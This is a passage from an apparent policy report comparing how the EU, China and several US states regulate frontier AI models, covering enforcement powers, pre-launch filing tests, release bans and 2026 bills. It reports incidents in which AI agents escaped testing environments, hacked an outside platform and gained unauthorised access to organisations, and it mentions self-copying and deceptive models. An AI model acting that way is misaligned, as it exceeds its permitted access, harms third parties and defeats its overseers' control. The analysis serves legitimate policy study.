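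| | General-purpose models | AI systems built on the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The developer must answer a request. | The AI Office can make a simple request, or compel an answer by decision. |
| Inspections | The Act gives no power to enter premises. | Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. |
| Removal from the market | The Commission requests it and can fine a refusal. | The AI Office can order corrective action, including withdrawal or recall. |
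| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same for most breaches by large companies |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

The daily penalties matter most for a company that decides to pay a fine and carry on. At the top rate, they would equal the maximum fine after about 219 days and keep growing. Nothing in Article 101 has the same effect on a developer that keeps a model on sale against the Commission's wishes, although the Commission could start a second case.

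The AI Office cannot use the stronger set of powers in place of the weaker one, because the stronger set is for enforcing the rules on AI systems, such as the ban on manipulative AI and the duty to label deepfakes. A chatbot can comply with all those rules while the model behind it helps someone plan a cyberattack. If a company publishes only a model's weights, it may have no system for the AI Office to inspect.

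### An office inside the Commission

The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside the department that handles digital policy, rather than as the independent body Parliament had wanted. The AI Office has no legal personality, so its acts are legally the Commission's. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office.

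Giving these powers to the Commission was quicker than creating a new agency, which would have needed its own founding law, budget and seat, and governments compete hard to host EU agencies. EU case law going back to the 1950s also limits how much discretion the institutions can give a separate agency, and deciding whether a risk justifies recalling a model requires a great deal of it. The Commission already fines companies directly under competition law and the Digital Services Act, so its power to fine AI developers was on firmer legal ground.

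The arrangement also protects the AI Office from national governments, because EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. A French minister could not order the Commission to leave a Mistral model on the market, whereas the Canadian minister would have been free to protect a domestic company.

The Commission is a political body with aims besides AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for the AI Office, is also charged with strengthening Europe's technology industry. The Commission's notice on the start of enforcement describes the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, as supporting work on "innovation and adoption" as well as model testing. Critics complained of a similar conflict at Canada's industry ministry. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, and in August 2025 President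 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Any order against OpenAI or Anthropic would come from the institution that has to negotiate with him. An independent agency would face the same threats but would not be held responsible for the tariffs.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the powers at 36. By either count, the unit is much smaller than Britain's AI Security Institute. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think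 tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

In response, the Omnibus added a clause entitling the AI Office to "adequate resources". The clause sets no amount and does not change the EU's budget procedure, so the office's funding still depends on what the Commission, Parliament and governments agree to spend.

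### Enforcement since August 2026

Before its binding powers began in August 2026, the Commission spent months seeking access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised fears of cyberattacks. Anthropic agreed only in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. While the Commission was still waiting, a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported his remark alongside OpenAI's offer to give the Commission access to one of its models.

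In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He also noted extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In EU practice a company may normally decline a simple request, and the Omnibus confirms this for AI systems. For models, Article 91 has no such exception and obliges the developer to answer.

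Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview but did not name the recipients. She said some developers had received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that one question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

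That question followed two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. By early December, the only enforcement steps on public record were requests for information.

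The investigation may also settle how far the Act applies to a developer's internal work. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin cites lawyers who argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers. The Act's preamble supports the opposite view, stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A preamble cannot override an Article, but judges use it to interpret one. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model that was already on the market when the test went wrong.

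If the lawyers are right, the interim power to keep a model off the market would be much less useful. The Commission can use that power only if there is an apparent infringement, and before a first release a developer would have few duties to infringe beyond the duty to notify. The Commission might learn that a model had escaped containment during testing and still be unable to restrict it until its release.

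## China: security assessment and filing before a public launch

Since 2023 China has had a government check before public launch, which the EU AI Act lacks for general-purpose models. Its legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a departmental rule that seven agencies issued in July 2023 and that took effect on 15 August. The lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The check mainly covers the content a service may generate and the model's training data, and barely addresses catastrophic risk.

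China still had no general AI law in November 2026. Several groups of scholars have written drafts, and the best-known one would require a government permit for the riskiest AI work.

### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that other companies access through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without filing anything.

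The Measures regulate services, so they are harder to apply to open-weight models, which generate nothing until someone runs them. A developer that offers a public chatbot must file it, but no article expressly requires the developer to wait before publishing the underlying model's weights. This gap matters because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older rules for online platforms and refers to services that could shape opinion or help people organise. A chatbot open to everyone easily meets this description. The requirement does not depend on computing power or dangerous capabilities, so a simple writing assistant and a frontier model face the same procedure.

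Apps that call a model already on file can take a shorter route by registering with the local cyberspace office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). An app built on an unfiled foreign model cannot use this route.

### How filing works and how long it takes

The CAC's draft of April 2023 required an assessment before launch. Article 17 of the final text does not say that a provider must file before launch. It refers providers to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a company ten working days after a service starts to file its algorithm. In practice, the authorities have added a second procedure for generative AI and expect providers to complete it before opening a service to the public. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result a "dual filing" requirement,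 in which providers file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative service with the provincial office.

The provider assesses its own service, or pays someone to do so, and submits the report with its application. Once the national CAC has accepted the filing, the provider must display the model's name and filing number where users can see them. Article 19 also requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to officials during inspections and to give technical help. Officials don't need to suspect harm first, whereas Canada's minister would have needed reasonable grounds to demand detailed records.

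The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies "one-on-one" guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had filed 216 large models by then, more than anywhere else in China. Though tolerable for a new product, a two-month wait is long for a frontier developer whose rivals release a model every few months.

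The number of accepted services grew from 64 by December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). It reached 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, when local registers listed another 955 apps and functions (CAC, *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services*, 2026). These counts leave out companies that failed or gave up, and they don't record how many changed their product to be accepted.

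The same announcement listed 133 new filings for September and October 2026 and only one change to an existing filing. Developers upgrade their models far more often than that. Providers may have submitted some upgrades as new filings, but they probably released many others after only their own reassessment, which the technical standard requires after an important update.

### The tests and the pass marks

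That standard is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which builds on a technical document of February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Its code, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing procedure, so a provider that wants a filing number has a strong reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to write it.

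Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then tests the collected data and the finished model. The pass marks for refusals in the last two rows come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that summarises the standard for businesses.

| Test | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
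| People check training data | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video, where used | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model answers risky questions | A bank of 2,000 questions | 90% of sampled answers free of any listed risk |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | 95% refused |
| Model answers questions it should not refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

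The last test stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The test's questions must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss these acceptably.

An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, individual rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of the values and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums total 850 and 280 questions respectively, and the provider chooses the remaining 870.

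Providers compile these question banks themselves. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the final score weaker evidence, because the developer may have trained the model on similar questions. The European Commission's rules guard against the same problem by letting its testers stop a developer from logging their work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

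### Catastrophic risk is mostly outside the tests

The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A tester could include a question about making a pathogen under "endangering national security" or harm to another person's health, but the standard does not require one. The tests also record a model's answers, and a model that refuses to answer may still have the dangerous knowledge. Someone who obtains the weights can often train the model to stop refusing.

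The standard's 90% pass mark would be far too low for a test of catastrophic risk. A regulator might accept a model that answers one risky question in ten offensively, but a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen that often would be unfit for release.

AGORA's 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* included content tests and also advised providers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for these risks, and the 2025 national standard has no equivalent passage. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but only as guidance.

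China's legislature also amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. The new version, in force since 1 January 2026, contains the law's first clause on AI safety and development, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2025). The clause commits the state to support AI research and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It gives officials a statutory basis for stricter rules later, but does not itself require developers to test for any particular danger or to delay a release.

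The main new rule of 2026 covered AI services that imitate human companions. In April the CAC and four other departments issued interim measures that impose security duties on these services from deployment to shutdown, according to GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026).

### Penalties, appeals and the Party

A provider that breaks the Interim Measures faces penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws are silent, Article 21 lets the authorities issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the breach by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The article sets no maximum length for a suspension. Under Article 20, the CAC tells other bodies to take "technical measures" against services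 from abroad that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

Local offices do much of the enforcement. In late 2025 the Shanghai office ran special campaigns to make generative AI companies comply with the rules, according to *China TMT* (2025), by the law firm Bird & Bird.

This arrangement lets the state act quickly and with fairly certain results. The CAC helps write the rules, decides on filings and can have a service suspended without first getting a judge's approval. The provider has to show that its service passes, so the CAC does not have to prove that a model is dangerous. Under Canada's bill and the EU AI Act, the authority has to make the case for stopping a model.

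Filing is formally a notification, and although it works much like a licence, it gives the company much less protection. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a department cannot create a licence by its own rule, and a licence applicant has a right to a decision within a fixed time and to written reasons for a refusal. The Interim Measures provide for neither. A company may in principle ask for administrative reconsideration and then sue. But the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, and the CAC's website carries both names. Chinese courts also work under Party leadership and have less power than the CAC, which a developer suing over a filing would be asking them to overrule.

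Political control can make a regulator more lenient as well as stricter. Beijing's officials presented their 216 filings and shorter waiting time as achievements of the city's digital economy. Officials who earn credit for the number of services they approve have a reason to help applicants pass, much as Canada's industry minister would have had a reason to spare a promising investor. If the leadership decided that a model threatened the Party, the same officials could stop it very quickly. The system is therefore likely to be reliable against the dangers the leadership cares about most, and much less predictable for other dangers.

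The procedure also hasn't kept China far behind in AI. The two open-weight models that the AI Security Institute found to be only months behind on cyber tasks are both Chinese. This is some evidence against the claim that any check before launch will cripple an industry. It is weaker evidence about how much a check for catastrophic risk would burden developers, because that check would need slower and more specialised tests than a bank of questions.

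### The Model AI Law and its negative list

The most developed proposal for a stricter system is the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*. A team under Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published it in August 2023 as a reference for legislators. It has no official status.

The draft would require companies to get a government permit before developing or releasing any AI on a "negative list". The term is familiar from Chinese investment policy, where anything not on the list is generally open. The US Senate bills that would make government testing a condition of release also require approval before release, but the draft's controls would start earlier. A development permit could cover a frontier model's training and internal use, and it would be needed before there were any weights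 to publish. If frontier models were on the list, the draft would therefore close the two largest gaps in the Interim Measures.

In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, said the experts' draft was unclear about which capabilities count as high-risk. The draft did not specify how officials would draw up the list of AI that needs a permit, or how permits would relate to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews. Zhou thought the balance between safety and innovation would depend on exactly what was on the list. Canada's bill similarly left its key definition open.

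Other provisions concern frontier models more directly. Developers of foundation models would need a yearly "social responsibility report" from an independent body made up mainly of outsiders. Two articles would require human control over AI, including autonomous AI. Zhou saw these provisions as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were coming to share some concerns.

The draft would also create a national AI office to take charge of AI regulation, which seven agencies now share. A single office could build a specialist staff and would spare companies some duplicate procedures. The office would still belong to a government under Party direction, so the change would improve coordination and expertise more than independence.

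*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* retains the negative list from the earlier text as the basis for licensing and registration. A rival draft from another group of scholars, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, focuses more on who is liable when people misuse AI and would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases.

### The national law in 2026

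Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, first put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023. More than three years later the government had published no draft. On 11 May 2026 the State Council promised in its new plan to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI. The national legislature's Standing Committee was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. It told the responsible bodies to research and draft legislation, which would be deliberated if circumstances allowed, according to Legal Daily's *China Proposes Faster Legislation on the Healthy Development of AI* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, again promised faster work on a comprehensive law, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation*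 (2026).

Scholars' drafts may differ greatly from the laws that follow. A CASS scholar helped draft a privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request. The effort then stalled for years, and little of that text remains in the law that took effect in 2021, according to DigiChina.

The newest drafts suggest that the pressure is now for fewer checks before launch. In the autumn of 2026, Zhejiang University published a proposal of 99 articles, cut from an initial 174 (Red Star News, *Zhejiang University's Expert Draft of the AI Law Released*, 2026). Scholars told Caixin that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch (*Zhejiang University's Proposed AI Law*, 2026). A second version followed on 7 November, with rules on when an AI agent may act for its user and who is responsible for its mistakes (Yang, *Zhejiang University Releases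 Version 2.0 of Its Proposed AI Law*, 2026).

Zhi Zhenfeng, a CASS legal scholar, told Legal Daily that legislators should eventually move algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law to make them more authoritative and effective. If legislators also turned filing into a true licence, applicants would gain the deadlines and written reasons they now lack.

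## California and New York: bans on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk

A legislature can ban dangerous releases without creating an office to approve models. Under such a ban, the developer judges whether its own model is too dangerous to release and, unlike a Chinese provider, doesn't wait for official approval. If the state disagrees with the developer's judgment, it has to go to court.

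California's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the state removed it before the law came into force. The laws enacted instead rely on published safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. In December 2026 California legislators introduced bills that would let a state office suspend a model.

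### Covered models and critical harm

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

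The bill defined four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity to public safety and security

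A model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been liable for harm that resulted from its chatbot repeating a textbook. The bill did not define how many casualties counted as "mass".

### Duties before training and the ban on release

Most of the developer's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, including harm that could result if others modified the model after release, for instance by removing its safeguards.

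The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training, the model itself and every derivative under its control. The protocol had to state when the developer would do this. When shutting down a model, the developer had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure, a hazard that Anderljung and colleagues had raised the year before. The duty did not cover copies of published weights on other people's computers because the developer did not control them.

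The bill banned developers from making a covered model available to the public or to customers if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also banned any use of such a model, including internal use, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. A company that used such a model to design its successor could therefore have broken the law without releasing anything.

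The ban would have restricted open-weight developers the most. They cannot monitor how their models are used or stop others from removing the safeguards, so they could lawfully have released a model with dangerous abilities only if its risk was reasonable without monitoring or safeguards.

"Unreasonable risk" is a familiar standard from negligence law, in which courts weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. Unlike a fixed list of forbidden abilities, the standard can apply to more capable models without regular updating. But courts usually judge reasonableness partly by industry practice, and frontier developers had little settled practice to compare, so two careful companies could have tested similar models and reached opposite conclusions about whether they were allowed to release them.

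### Enforcement by the Attorney General

California's Attorney General, whom voters elect separately from the governor, would have enforced the bill. It would have required the developer to send the Attorney General the redacted protocol before training and the full version on request, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the Attorney General could have requested the unredacted audit report.

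Through these duties, the Attorney General would have learned that a company was about to train a frontier model, but not necessarily what the tests had found. The developer would have had up to 30 days after release to submit its first statement of compliance, so a dangerous model could have been public for weeks before the state received a document about its release, unless an employee had come forward under the bill's whistleblower protections.

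If the Attorney General had learned of a dangerous launch in time, the remedy would have been an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The state would have had the burden of proving to a judge that the risk was unreasonable, as the burden of proof also lies with the European Commission. California case law would have helped the state. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that if a public body seeks an injunction that a law specifically provides for, and will probably win the case, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can try to rebut this presumption.

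Fines were a weaker threat. For the most serious violations, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the first fine could not exceed $10 million. Amendments in August 2024 limited these fines to violations that had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

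### From a Frontier Model Division to a nine-member board

The proposed regulator's role shrank as the bill advanced. An early draft in the California Legislature's records would have required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about it. The draft would also have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, issued standards and guidance, and held confidential meetings where developers could compare methods.

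Amendments in June 2024 placed the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models and allowed the definition of a covered model to be changed by regulation (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The August amendments abolished the Division and enlarged the board to nine. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the governor and both houses of the legislature would have appointed the members, who had to include people from the open-source community, the AI industry and AI safety, and experts on weapons and on cybersecurity. The board would have approved the state's regulations on computing thresholds and audits, but its guidance on preventing risk would not have been binding.

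| Version | Body | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Frontier Model Division | Review certifications, advise the Attorney General, issue standards and guidance |
| June 2024 | Division under a five-member board | The same kind of work, plus updating which models the law covered |
| August 2024 | Nine-member board, no Division | Approve regulations on thresholds and audits, issue non-binding guidance |

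None of these bodies could have delayed or blocked a model's release. The loss of the Division still mattered because the state would have had staff dedicated to reading developers' safety documents. Without them, the Attorney General's lawyers would have had to find their own experts, probably in a hurry, to persuade a judge that a company had misjudged its own model.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He argued that regulation should be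 based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that the state had no role in national security.

Wiener answered that the large developers' voluntary commitments were unenforceable, and that leading AI scientists had helped to write the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in Wiener's press release that catastrophic threats might arise quickly, and called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

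Newsom's point about small models was sound, and regulators could not have fixed the problem under the bill. The state could have changed the threshold for computing operations by regulation, but the $100 million minimum could change only with inflation, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. But that is a reason to widen the bill, which fits poorly with his complaint that it already covered too much. His argument about where a model is used applies better to software that screens job applicants than to a frontier model. Developers of general-purpose models rarely know where people will use them, and they can't know if the weights are open.

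### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its ban was even plainer than California's. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to be caused or materially enabled through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model, except for use required for development and testing.

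The bill used the 10²⁶ threshold, which MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* traces to a 2023 executive order of President Biden. It partly met Newsom's objection by also covering some smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation. It created no new regulator, but the state's Attorney General could sue for an injunction or for fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations.

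Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. The amendments to this Act removed the release ban and replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's new law. They also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the two states.

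The amendments removed the prohibition but added a regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in New York. SB 1047 had lost its own proposed agency during its passage. The New York office can make rules and will publish annual reports on frontier developers. It has begun to register large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, before the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office can ask for a company's safety plan but cannot stop a launch if the plan is poor.

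### SB 53 and SB 315

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026. A press release from the Governor of California (2025) described the act as a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry grow.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must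 report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Act requires developers to explain their safety practices but lets them set their own standard of safety. Under the July 2025 draft, a developer could launch a model that would pose a catastrophic risk as long as it published its reasons, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The draft also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to have that ability. The committee wanted annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them before the final vote.

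In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which resembles the California Act and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states' laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The California Legislature took a similar view in *California SB 53* (2025), but acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

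SB 53 faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their testing environments. It was unclear whether any of the incidents met the Act's threshold for a report, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Much of what the public learned came from the companies' voluntary disclosures. The July 2025 draft's definition of a reportable incident included a loss of control that damaged property, but the enacted Act includes one only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that hacks another company can therefore do a good deal of damage without meeting that part of the definition.

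### If a developer plans an unsafe launch

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its next model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the developer decides to release it anyway. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have let the state ask a judge to forbid the release. Under the laws that replaced them, no California, New York or Illinois official can order the developer to delay it.

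California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. If the framework promises not to release a model that poses unreasonable risk without certain safeguards, releasing one without them is a violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. The developer can avoid the violation by changing the framework before the launch, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Lying about the risk is also illegal, but the law may allow a developer to admit the risk and release the model anyway.

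The attorneys general might sue under older statutes. California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality. Either attorney general would first need to identify an illegal act. In California, the most promising candidate is a breach of the company's published framework, but a court might order the company to follow its framework rather than keep the model off the market.

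### The California bills of December 2026

The summer's incidents changed Newsom's position. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety laws, including a requirement for a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies' recommendations appeared two months later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

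By then, Newsom had signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the safety of AI models. The recommendations would make independent oversight mandatory.

Legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December. The main one is AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would amend SB 53 and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. Bauer-Kahan's office says the reporting rules would cover loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Reports would be due within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

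Companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development would also have to accept "embedded evaluators" assigned by the state. This would fix a weakness of SB 1047, under which the Attorney General might have learned a model's test results only after its release.

AB 1 would also give the Office of Emergency Services power to issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Unlike the Attorney General under SB 1047, the office could act without a court order. Bauer-Kahan's summary describes the orders as a way to contain a critical safety incident or to get information about one. If the office could issue orders only after an incident, the power would be better suited to a model that had escaped its developer's control than to one that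 had only failed its tests. The summary doesn't mention a maximum duration for the orders or a way to appeal them.

The choice of office also has drawbacks. It mostly handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods, so it would need new expertise to judge a frontier model. The governor also appoints its director, whereas SB 1047 let an independently elected official decide whether to sue and a court decide whether to stop a model.

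Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, concerns the pace of development. Developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or restrict the internal deployment of models that automate AI research. It could take these steps even when no launch was imminent.

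Mowshowitz supports both bills but calls SB 27 much more aggressive. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he would have feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He also quotes an AI researcher known as Roon, who thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about limits on the share of computing power that companies may use for research. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a Senate package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems.

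All these bills are at the first stage, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27. Governor Newsom's term ends in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bills. A draft bill in Congress would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years.

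## US Senate bills that make government testing a condition of release

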